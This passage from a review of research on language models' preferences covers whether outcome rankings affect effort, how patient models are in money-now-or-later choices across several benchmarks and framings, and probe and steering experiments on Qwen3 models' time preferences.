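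Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in three other ways, to check that the quality of the writing could change and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the first version won, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured outcome or disfavoured outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
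| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Having a favoured outcome at stake made no detectable difference to the essays. The interval is consistent with a small effect, but not with one nearly as large as the effect of a plea for effort. There was still no detectable difference when the two outcomes were further apart in a model's ranking, or when the models could reason before writing. Extra tests on tasks with right answers gave the same result. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% with a favoured outcome at stake, 59.5% with a disfavoured one and 57.3% with none.

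The plea made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer texts, so part of its effect may come from length rather than care. The effect still shows that, without the plea, the models were not writing the best text they could by the judges' standards.

For the harmful outcomes, the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The writing got worse with these outcomes, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The promised outcome can therefore affect the work, although each model's own ranking of outcomes that were mostly good or at least ordinary had no effect.

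A model might also have preferences without letting them affect its effort. Developers want an assistant to write equally well for every customer, and the prompts encouraged this by telling the models to focus solely on the task. Zhou and Ackerman's results fit this explanation as well as they fit the absence of any motive, so they are stronger evidence against using the rankings to predict effort than against the models having preferences.

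### Preferences as habits of choice

The best defence of stable preferences starts from Wang and colleagues' modest definition of a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which requires neither feelings nor extra effort. By that definition, Zhou and Ackerman measured the wrong thing, and the natural measure is what a model does when the decision is its own. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models chose a task and then had to carry it out. Different models also ranked types of question similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models, which would be hard to explain if the choices were arbitrary.

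There is some support for this outside their experiments. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model's preferences could therefore affect which charity a user gives to, even if they don't affect how well the model writes.

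Defenders can also argue that inconsistent choices do not prove that preferences are absent, since a chooser may have preferences and follow them imperfectly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the preferences and the imperfections together. This predicted held-out decisions better than estimating preferences alone, or fixing preferences at their intended values and estimating only the imperfections. The result answers the objection that any dip or cycle shows that a model has no preferences. It answers Ford and colleagues less well, because their method averages out random errors and still finds that the answers depend on the type of question.

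A fitted ranking predicts choices best when they resemble those used to fit it. Someone who knows a model's ranking of policies can predict its choice between two more policies from the same list about nine times in ten. There is less reason to be confident about how the model will respond to a slightly altered policy or a request for a dollar value, and no good reason to expect it to work harder for the policies it ranks highly. The evidence is mixed even for choices that determine what the model does. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate consistency in models' revealed preferences.

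This claim is narrower than the worry raised by the original rankings, which was that a model that values some lives above others might act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. That would require the ranking to guide the model's actions across many different situations. None of these experiments followed a model through a long task in which it could pursue an outcome nobody had asked for.

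It is also unclear whose preferences the rankings describe. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple formula to predict the task choices of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B from their internal activity. When a model was playing an evil character, pushing its activity towards the values that the formula associates with a favoured task made it more evil. The activity that the formula picks out therefore seems to reflect what suits the current character rather than a fixed set of underlying goals. If so, a ranking measured in the default role of helpful assistant may be stable while the model stays in that role, but could change if a prompt changes the role.

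## Money now or more money later: how patient models are

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much their timing affects a model's choices. To measure this, researchers offer a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later and find the amount at which the model starts choosing to wait. In 2023, GPT-4 chose to wait a year only for more than twice the money. Most of the leading models of 2024 and 2025 chose to wait a year for 4% to 8% more. The questions changed along with the models, so the difference may not reflect growing foresight.

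### The impatience of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told two OpenAI models to act as survey participants who earn tokens. The sooner option was always 1,000 tokens in a month. The later option came 1 to 36 months after that and paid

later amount = 1,000 · (1 + i)^(d/12)

where d is the extra wait in months and i is a yearly interest rate between 5% and 200%. Waiting an extra year therefore paid 1,050 tokens at the lowest rate and 3,000 at the highest. The two economists asked in 22 languages and listed each option first half the time.

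GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and this share hardly changed as the interest rate rose from 5% to 200%. Goli and Singh conclude that the model compares dates first, and amounts only if the dates are equal. Strictly following this rule would mean never choosing the later reward and always choosing the larger of two sums due on the same day. GPT-3.5 chose the larger same-day sum only 74% of the time, so its answers were also very noisy. It did not always ignore returns, however. When Chen and colleagues had it divide a budget between today and next month, its choices responded strongly to prices.

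GPT-4 waited more often when waiting paid more, so Goli and Singh could estimate its discount rate. The estimates were roughly 170% to 220% a year, depending on the group of languages. At 200%, a token in a year is worth a third of a token now. When they asked GPT-4 to think step by step, the estimates fell to between 120% and 147%. With US dollars instead of tokens, the rate in English was 119%. Earlier studies of people, also using dollars, found rates of 4% to 30%.

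GPT-4 was somewhat more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, whose speakers can describe tomorrow in the present tense. Some economists have found that speakers of such languages save more. But the evidence that grammar affected GPT-4 is weak. The difference between the two groups was small compared with the differences between individual languages. GPT-4 took the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian. The ranking of languages also changed a great deal with the model and the style of prompt.

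Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They gave nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay, which ranged from one month to 50 years, and a smaller sum immediately. For each delay, they found the immediate sum at which a model switched from waiting to taking the money, and then fitted the hyperbolic formula from the first section.

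To pass an initial competence test, a model had to value the $1,000 less as the delay grew and prefer some money to none. Six of the nine failed, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two Llama 2 models, which sometimes chose $0 now over money later. The three that passed (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) all discounted the future more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment. The formula fitted the two GPT-4 models almost perfectly but explained only 57% of the variation in Gemini's switching points.

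Ross and colleagues call this behaviour much more irrational than rational, but acknowledge that there is no agreed rational discount rate, because the right one depends on interest rates. Steep discounting is not inconsistent in itself, so the clearest failures in these two studies are GPT-3.5's indifference to interest and the choice of nothing over something.

### One hundred dollars now, on a user's behalf

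Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of newer models as part of *EconEvals*, a set of economic tests for language models. The model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and it must explain its choice. The one-year offers run from $101 to $120 in steps of a dollar, and the one-month offers from $100.10 to $105 in steps of ten cents. There are 240 offers in total, and Fish and colleagues put each one to a model 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time.

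They then look for the one interest rate that best describes all the answers. Someone with a yearly rate r, compounded continuously, is indifferent between $100 now and

X = 100 · e^(rT)

after T years. At 5%, X is $100.42 after a month, $105.13 after a year and $128.40 after five years. A perfectly consistent chooser with this rate refuses every offer below X and accepts every offer above it. The reliability score measures how closely a model comes to this pattern:

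reliability = 1 − average of |share of answers that wait − share predicted by r|

The average is taken first over the whole range of offers at each delay, then over the four delays. The reported interest rate is the one with the highest reliability.

Suppose that, for one-year offers, a model never waits for less than $104, always waits for more than $108, and waits half the time in between. Any cutoff between $104 and $108 mispredicts half the choices in that $4 interval. The full range of offers is $19, so the reliability is 1 − (0.5 × 4)/19, or about 0.89. All these cutoffs fit equally well, so the method uses the middle rate, about 5.8%. A model that chose at random would have a reliability of 0.5.

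A third score, for competency, measures whether a model can do the arithmetic. The prompt states which interest rate the user wants the model to apply, and the offers are close to the cutoff. For a rate of 5% and a delay of one year, they are $104, $105, $106 and $107. The 15 models tested answered correctly 94% to 100% of the time, so their rates in the main test are unlikely to come from an inability to compare the sums.

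| | Interest rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 |
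| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 |

Fourteen of the 16 discount rates lie between 3.8% and 7.5%. Newer models tended to be more reliable, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in reliability between models (R² = 0.52). Reasoning modes may explain some of this trend. The six models that used one averaged 0.93 for reliability and the other ten averaged 0.87, but the Claude models, including the newest, all ran with theirs switched off. Claude 4.5 Opus still scored 0.95, so a model can be reliable without using a reasoning mode. All the models had to explain their choices, so even those not using a reasoning mode could have worked through the calculations in their answers.

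Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the clearest exception to the trend. It was one of the newest models and among the best at the other economic tasks in *EconEvals*, but it was about twice as impatient as Gemini 2.5 Pro and less reliable. Its reliability was low partly because a single discount rate was used for all delays, when its rate was far higher at one month than at five years. When Fish and colleagues fitted each delay separately, its reliability was at least 0.89 for each.

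In one of 20 answers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month. It gave three reasons: the user might need cash, the payer might default or the user might forget to collect, and the extra $5 was too little for the trouble of waiting. None of these is a dislike of delay itself. *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on the theory of discounting, similarly argues that uncertainty combined with risk aversion often looks like discounting in people and animals. In the marshmallow test, for example, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the children who waited longer did so partly because they trusted the experimenter to keep the promise. A model's measured interest rate can likewise partly reflect doubts about whether the money will arrive.

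### How far to trust the fitted rates

The fit for the overall score covers only rates from 0% to 20%. None of the 16 models came close to the upper limit, so it probably didn't distort their results. But a model with a rate of 119% a year, like the GPT-4 of 2023, would refuse every offer in the test, since even the best one-year offer is only $120. The method would then give a rate of 20% and a reliability of about 0.75, making the model look moderately impatient and rather erratic even though it had followed one rule throughout.

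Fish and colleagues also checked whether the results depend on the prompt. They repeated the test on six models, adding one of 36 names for the user. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in interest rates, and the name made no significant difference overall. However, adding a name is a mild change. Buchanan and Foster shifted a model's attitude to risk by changing a few words in the description of a portfolio choice. The test with names is weak evidence of what would happen if the model chose for itself, or for somebody with debts.

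Telling a model to choose for a user may affect how patient it appears. Nothing in the instruction suggests that the user needs the money soon, so the model has little reason to discount later payments by more than an ordinary rate of return. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's attitude to losses differed depending on whether it played a person of a certain age or advised one. Nobody has made the same comparison for *EconEvals*' patience test.

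High reliability in this test also doesn't guarantee orderly choices in others. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models similar choices between smaller sums, with later rewards of around $25, $55 or $85. An orderly chooser waits more often as the extra money for waiting increases and less often as the delay gets longer. Most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, did not show this pattern. Models may have done better in *EconEvals* because a round $100 and a delay of exactly one year make the interest rate easy to see.

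### The Kirby questionnaire

Psychologists often measure patience with the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Kris Kirby and colleagues published in 1999. Each of its 27 questions offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one after a delay of between a week and about six months. Researchers use the answers to calculate k, the daily discount rate in the hyperbolic formula. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* notes that people's scores are stable enough over a year for researchers to treat k as a personal trait.

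Each question has a value of k at which the two options are equally good:

k = (later sum / sooner sum − 1) / delay in days

For a choice between $31 today and $85 in seven days, the break-even k is (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25. Anyone with a lower k should wait. The scorer tries values of k between the break-even values of the 27 questions and picks the one that agrees with the most answers. Scores therefore come in steps, and two people with the same score are only roughly equally patient.

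Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the questionnaire to unspecified versions of Claude and Gemini and to two small Qwen3 models. Claude, Gemini and the larger Qwen3 model all scored k = 0.0016, a value consistent with 25 of their 27 answers. The smaller Qwen3 model scored 0.0025. In Kirby's original study, people who did not use drugs scored 0.013 and people addicted to heroin scored 0.025. By this measure, Claude and Gemini discount the future about one-eighth as steeply as people who do not use drugs.

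They still look far less patient than the models in *EconEvals*. With k = 0.0016, $100 now is worth the same as 100 × (1 + 0.0016 × 365), or about $158 in a year. At the 5.3% rate of Claude 4.5 Opus, it is worth the same as about $105. The next table converts results from all the instruments into the later sum that is worth as much as $100 now:

| | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 1 year |
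|---|---|---|---|
| People, Kirby's study (k = 0.013) | $139.00 | $337 | $575 |
| People, dollar studies cited by Goli and Singh (4% to 30%) | $100.33 to $102.21 | $102 to $114 | $104 to $130 |
| GPT-4 in 2023, dollars (119%) | $106.74 | $148 | $219 |
| Claude and Gemini, Kirby questionnaire (k = 0.0016) | $104.80 | $129 | $158 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, *EconEvals* (11.3%) | $100.95 | $106 | $112 |
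| Claude 4.5 Opus, *EconEvals* (5.3%) | $100.44 | $103 | $105 |

The one-year figures for the questionnaire are extrapolations, since its longest delay is about six months. But the gap is already large at six months, so the extrapolation doesn't create it.

The choice of formula doesn't create it either. One of the least generous questions in the questionnaire offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days, a return of about 5.8% a year. Someone with a discount rate of 5.3% would wait on all 27 questions, which would give the lowest possible k. Claude and Gemini must have taken the immediate money on several questions where that person would wait.

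The human results differ even more than those of the models. People in Kirby's study would want $575 to wait a year, while those in the dollar studies would want at most $130. The size of the sums may explain part of this difference. *Why wait?* notes that people discount small rewards more steeply than large ones, and none of the sums in Kirby's questionnaire exceeds $85. Whether a model counts as more patient than people therefore depends on which people it is compared with. GPT-4 was much less patient than the participants in the dollar studies but, by the same estimate, more patient than those in Kirby's. Claude and Gemini were much more patient than the people in Kirby's study but less patient than those in the dollar studies.

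The same model can look patient or impatient depending on how its patience is measured. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took the 27 questions and varied the later sum to find the point where the model changed its answer. For the smaller Qwen3 model, they found such a point on 26 questions, and the median k was 0.018, which is seven times its score on the ordinary questionnaire and higher than the human figure of 0.013. The larger Qwen3 model had a median of 0.057, but this comes from only eight questions, because the search found no such point on the other 19.

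### Foresight, interest rates or different questions

The models in *EconEvals* may have low discount rates because they apply market interest rates. US government bonds paid around 4% to 5% for much of 2024 and 2025, close to many of the fitted rates. A standard argument in economics is that anyone who can save and borrow at the market rate should use it for choices like these, however impatient they are. If $105 in a year is worth more than $100 today at that rate, the user can choose the $105 and borrow against it to spend now. A model that applies this argument will look patient whether or not it has any preference about when money arrives. The competency scores show that models can apply an interest rate given in the prompt, so they may use a familiar rate when the prompt doesn't give one.

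A simple experiment could test this by stating in some prompts that the user's savings account pays 1% and in others that it pays 15%, without telling the model which rate to use. If the model's cutoff moved with the account's rate, its patience would mostly reflect knowledge of finance. If the cutoff stayed near 5%, its patience would be more like a fixed taste or a habit.

The Kirby results are harder to explain by knowledge of interest rates, because k = 0.0016 implies a return far above anything a bank pays. The models may have been less patient on the questionnaire because they had to answer with a single word, whereas *EconEvals* asked for an explanation. GPT-4 was more patient when it reasoned step by step. The small sums may also have made the models less patient, since an extra dollar in four months may not seem worth the trouble. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave this as one of its reasons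 for taking the $100.

Foresight has less support as an explanation. It would mean working out an action's consequences and choosing accordingly, but the prompts in these tests already state both outcomes, and the model receives neither. The reasons models write down are also ones people give. Goli and Singh sorted GPT-4's explanations by topic and found risk and uncertainty, other ways to invest the money, and urgent needs. Risk came up more often as the delay grew. GPT-4 has no money to invest or bills to pay, so these considerations presumably came from human writing about money. A prompt can also change how patient a model appears. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

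Most of the apparent change since 2023 could come from differences in the questions. Goli and Singh addressed the model as a survey participant, asked about tokens and offered up to 200% interest. Fish and colleagues addressed it as an assistant, asked about a user's dollars and offered at most 20% over one year. The studies had no models in common. The closest comparison is between GPT-4, with a discount rate of 119% in dollars, and GPT-4o, with 6.7%. OpenAI released them about a year apart, and neither is a reasoning model, so reasoning does not explain the drop.

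The changes are much smaller when the questions stay the same. Within *EconEvals*, the rate fell from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 4.9% for GPT-5, and from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus. For Google's models, it fell from 7.4% to 5.4% and then rose to 11.3%. These changes are too small and inconsistent to be evidence of a steady rise in patience that could account for a fall from over 100% to about 5%. Giving the *EconEvals* questions to the 2023 version of GPT-4, with a wider range of offers, would show how much of that fall is due to the models.

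## Time preferences under different framings, delays and deadlines

If patience were a stable trait of a model, one discount curve would describe its choices at every delay and in every wording. The curve's shape would matter as well as its steepness, because a hyperbolic chooser, unlike an exponential one, abandons some of its plans.

### What a hyperbolic curve implies

Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these estimates. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while the exponential curve fitted them poorly. They excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve and report that, among the rest, hyperbolic fits get better and exponential fits get worse as models get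 larger.

They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbolic curve flattens out at long delays. But it gives the future more weight only in comparison with an exponential curve that starts equally steeply. The table shows what $1,000 is worth now to three made-up choosers:

| | In 1 month | In 1 year | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 per month | $909 | $455 | $143 |
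| Exponential, δ = 0.909 per month | $909 | $319 | $3 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 per month | $990 | $886 | $547 |

The patient exponential chooser values the five-year reward almost four times as highly as the hyperbolic chooser does, so a better hyperbolic fit is no evidence that a model gives more weight to the future. Evidence of that would come from the sums that models demanded for waiting.

A hyperbolic curve is also odd evidence of foresight, because it implies preferences that reverse over time. The hyperbolic chooser in the table would plan to take $1,150 in 14 months over $1,000 in 12 months, but would switch to the $1,000 once it became available.

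It is unclear whether GPT-4o would do this, because the smaller sum was available immediately in every question. Its discount rate may depend on the length of a wait and not on when the wait begins. If so, it would discount the larger sum as much for a two-month wait starting next year as for one starting today, and its choice would stay the same.

The direct test for preference reversal is to delay both rewards equally and see whether the choice changes. *Sparks of Rationality* includes suitable questions, such as a choice between $20 today and $25 in two weeks, with versions that delay both payments by two or four weeks. But its analysis uses only the gap between the two dates, which makes all three versions count as the same choice, so it can't reveal a reversal.

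### Present bias from two questions

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, estimated present bias without moving both rewards. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, what sum X in one year and what sum Y in ten years would be as attractive as $100 now. They assumed that a reward x after t years is worth β·δ^t·x today. Here δ is an ordinary yearly discount factor, and β is an extra markdown on everything that isn't immediate. A β below 1 means present bias. The two answers give

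100 = β·δ·X and 100 = β·δ¹⁰·Y, so δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δ·X)

Applying these formulas to median answers from the study gives the following:

| | X | Y | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 countries and seven models together | $200 | $1,000 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Seven models | $105 | $259 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Lowest X and highest Y from any model | $100 | $310 | 0.88 | 1.13 |

The paper reports a β of 1.13 for Gemini, which suggests that Gemini's typical answer was $0 extra for waiting one year and $310 extra for waiting ten.

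The typical model therefore showed the opposite of present bias, with a discount rate of 5% for the first year and nearly 11% for each later one. A model with these rates would wait a year for $107 rather than take $100 today, but would prefer $100 in five years to $107 in six. This may be because the models chose a familiar interest rate for each question separately, such as 10%, at which $100 grows to $259 in ten years, or 12%, at which it grows to $311, without making the two answers agree.

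Erdem and Ashok also report a δ above 1 for four models, meaning that a reward gains value the longer it takes to arrive. They treat this as a failure of reasoning. However, these δ values are hard to reconcile with their table, because a δ above 1 requires X to be larger than Y, and no model had a median X above $110 or a median Y below $150.

The models' answers to two kinds of question in the study were more clearly inconsistent. At least two of the seven models usually took $3,400 this month over $3,800 next month, turning down almost 12% extra for a one-month wait. Yet when the models could name the sum themselves, none typically asked for more than 10% extra to wait a year.

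### Larger sums, losses and added zeros

The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models discount exponentially, which conflicts with the curves that Mazeika and colleagues found. The two studies may have used different models or delays. The preprint's main finding is that models share three human sensitivities to how a choice about waiting is presented:

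- **Magnitude effect:** people are more patient when both sums are larger. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology tests for language models, offers $500 now or $550 in a year in one version and $5,000 now or $5,500 in a year in another.
- **Sign effect:** people discount losses less steeply than gains. A third version in the same benchmark asks whether to pay $500 now or $550 in a year.
- **Hidden-zero effect:** people become more patient when the prompt spells out that the sooner option pays nothing later. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) gives the example of someone who is undecided between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. If the first option becomes "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", they prefer the £120. Adding "£0 today" to the second option has no such effect.

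Of these, the hidden-zero effect is the best evidence of inconsistency, because the extra words don't change the payments. The other two involve different outcomes, so a consistent chooser could show them. For example, someone who needs at least $5 extra to accept any wait would refuse to wait for $52 instead of $50 but would wait for $520 instead of $500.

The preprint suggests that associations between words cause these effects. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for words with related meanings. The embeddings of large sums of money were closer to those of words about delay and the future than the embeddings of small sums were. This correlation fits the magnitude effect, but it doesn't show that the embeddings cause the choices.

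The preprint also argues that the models were not repeating published findings, because they differed from people in two ways. They discounted exponentially rather than hyperbolically, and they did not show the decimal effect, in which people discount a sum such as $25.12 less steeply than a round $25.00. The exponential discounting is stronger evidence, because hyperbolic discounting is among the best-known results in the field and surely appears in the models' training data. Few texts discuss the decimal effect, so a model that was repeating published findings might not show it either.

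### Telling a model to think of the future

Mazyaki and colleagues tried to change the patience of 12 models with a single instruction to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. The models then read eight questions, each offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. Each model gave the number of the first question at which it would choose to wait.

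The researchers converted each answer into a discount factor and compared the factors under the two instructions. The largest possible difference was 0.33. Of the twelve models, only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to it. GPT-4o sometimes gave less patient answers when told to be future-oriented.

The answer format may explain some of these failures. A more patient model switches to waiting at an earlier question, so it must give a smaller number. A model that associates the future with larger numbers and doesn't work through the questions will look impatient. The test therefore measures both how far a model's patience can shift and how well the model translates an instruction into a number.

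Roles also changed the answers of the two reasoning models. Their answers were more patient when they played a finance minister and less patient when they imagined a national disaster. The country they were told they lived in made no difference. When the researchers asked DeepSeek how it had reached its answer, it replied that it had used a model of common human decisions and that it had no use for money.

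Some roles led to choices that make no financial sense. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the larger of their two small Qwen3 models to reason step by step while playing a person addicted to heroin. It chose to wait 117 days for the same sum it could have had immediately, and its stated reason was that the delay might help with impulse control. The smaller model made a similarly poor choice without being given a role, taking $31 today over $620 in a week and citing inflation as one of its reasons.

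### When longer waits need less compensation

Reasoning can also change how a model trades delay against money. *Sparks of Rationality* describes this trade-off with the formula

P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁·d + b₂·r)))

where d is the delay in days between the two payments and r is the extra money for waiting, as a percentage of the sooner sum. An orderly chooser has a negative b₁ and a positive b₂. The chooser is undecided when the expression in the inner brackets is zero, which means that

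r = −(b₀ + b₁·d) / b₂

For an orderly chooser, r rises with the delay. If b₀ = −1, b₁ = −0.01 and b₂ = 0.05, the chooser requires 26% more money to wait 30 days and 38% more to wait 90 days.

For Qwen3-4B with thinking mode on, the extra amount required fell as the delay grew. Qwen3-8B showed the clearest orderly pattern both with and without thinking, but the required amounts differed between the two modes, so any estimate of its patience would have to specify the mode.

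This is an exception to the study's other results, in which models that reasoned more often made choices that followed the basic rules of rational choice. As with anchoring, reasoning may help less here because the model has nothing to calculate unless it brings in an interest rate.

### Rewards that arrive too late

A deadline makes some choices between sooner and later rewards easier to score. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Most prompts also gave a deadline by which the outcome had to arrive to count. With a two-year deadline, the larger sum arrives too late, so the coherent choice is the $20,000, however patient the model is.

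The researchers wrote 960 prompts, combining ten settings for the deadline (including none) with three sizes of the larger reward, eight scenarios, two styles of label and both orders of the options. The coherence score covers deadlines of one, two and five years, when only the $20,000 can arrive in time. The table shows how often four models chose the ten-year reward:

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B, thinking off | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
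|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

The first model, a later version of the second, has no thinking mode. Its figures near 50% come from position bias, not uncertainty. When the researchers swapped the order of the two options, it gave the same answer in only 6% of pairs at one year, none at two years and 6% at five. Otherwise, it chose whichever option came first, whether the larger reward was $100,000 or $500,000.

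Without a deadline, the same model appeared to firmly prefer waiting. It chose the ten-year reward 92% of the time with the options in one order and 100% in the other. Testing it only without deadlines would not have revealed that it couldn't take them into account.

The score counts money that arrives after the deadline as worthless. Someone with a five-year horizon might still value $500,000 five years later, which could justify some of the older Qwen3-4B's choices, but not answers that change with the order of the options.

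Only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, answered coherently 95% to 100% of the time. But Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models were following a crude rule, "under ten years means short-term". The Claude models almost never chose the larger reward when the deadline was under ten years, and chose it about 99% of the time when the deadline was ten years.

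This jump is weak evidence for a crude rule, because the larger reward arrives after exactly ten years and correct reasoning would produce the same jump. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provide better evidence, because they relied on the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, but they also did this with no deadline. Haiku chose the larger reward every time when it was listed second and 23% of the time when it was listed first. Both models may have correctly treated a 20-year deadline as ruling out neither reward, and had no firm preference between them.

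That explanation doesn't account for the ten-year deadline, which also rules out neither reward, yet the models reliably chose the larger one there. They may have picked the reward whose date matched the deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 shows no sign of following a crude rule, because it also chose the larger reward at least 97% of the time at 20 and 50 years. Delivering the larger reward after seven years would settle the question. A model that reasons about the deadline would then switch to the larger reward at seven years, while one with a fixed rule would still switch at ten.

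The prompts without a deadline also allow a rough comparison with other measures of patience. GPT-5.4 chose to wait for $100,000 instead of taking $20,000 only 62.5% of the time, although waiting earns about 18% a year. In the tests by Fish and colleagues, its predecessor GPT-5 waited for a return of about 5% a year. The change of model may explain some of the difference, but so may the longer delay and larger sums.

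### Where the choice forms in the network

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also searched Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for the parts that determine its choices about time. The network has 36 layers, which process the text one after another. The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers that use a layer's internal activity to predict whether an answer is short-term or long-term. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time.

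A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. To test this, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and measured how far the second choice moved towards the first:

recovery = (y_patched − y_second) / (y_first − y_second)

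Here y is the score of the long-term answer minus the score of the short-term one. If y is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second, and patching the component raises y in the second run to 0, the component recovers half of the difference.

Patching, probing and a faster method that estimates each component's effect all identified layers 17 to 35 as important. The attention component of layer 24, which carries information between parts of the text, was especially important. The choice formed at the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply. Activity for short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily before this boundary and was cleanly separated by the end of it.

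The region is large, covering 19 of 36 layers, and it isn't specific to time. Another probe used much of the same region to detect, with about 95% accuracy, whether a chain of arithmetic contained an earlier mistake. These layers may be where the model determines many kinds of answers.

In nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the choice became fixed roughly two thirds of the way through the network, but the effect of the best attention component shrank with scale. It recovered about 90% of the difference in the smallest models and only 18% to 30% in those with four billion parameters or more. The figures for the smallest models are less reliable, because some of them barely distinguished the two prompts. If the trend is real, larger models spread the decision over more components, so changing any one of them would have less effect.

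### Adding patience to the network

The same researchers then tried to change the model's choices by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers, a vector, to a layer's activity while the model runs:

new activity = old activity + α · v

The vector v is the direction that the best probe associated with long-term answers, and α is the strength of the steering. At layer 22, with α = 50, the average score in favour of long-term answers rose from 0.17 to 1.39. The scores are logarithmic, so the odds of a long-term answer rose by a factor of exp(1.22), or about 3.4. For a typical pair of answers, that would raise the probability of the long-term one from about 54% to 80%. Steering in the opposite direction made the model's advice focus more on immediate emergencies and less on strategy.

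Text quality deteriorated at a steering strength of 60, close to the strength that produced the largest useful effect. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, while the probe detected the preference best at layer 26. The model may already have used much of the information by layer 26, which would make steering there less effective.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested whether such a vector also affects choices about money. They built it for the larger Qwen3-32B from pairs of answers to questions about plans and priorities. For a project roadmap, the short-term answer was "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and the long-term answer was "What position we want in 10 years". The vector is the model's average activity for the long-term answers minus its average activity for the short-term ones.

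They then described offers of one sum now or a larger sum after a delay of between an hour and ten years, and asked the model which to take. The table shows the results of steering at layer 40. The multiple is the later sum divided by the immediate one at the point where the model was indifferent, averaged over all delays:

| | Multiple needed to wait | Chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards the short term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
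| No steering | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Pushed towards the long term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

When a vector pushed the model towards the short term, the model always took the immediate sum over one due in ten years, even if the later sum was 100 times as large. Random vectors of the same size had smaller effects with no consistent direction, so the result depends on the vector's content and not just on disturbing the network. However, the push was very strong, at more than a third of the size of the model's normal activity.

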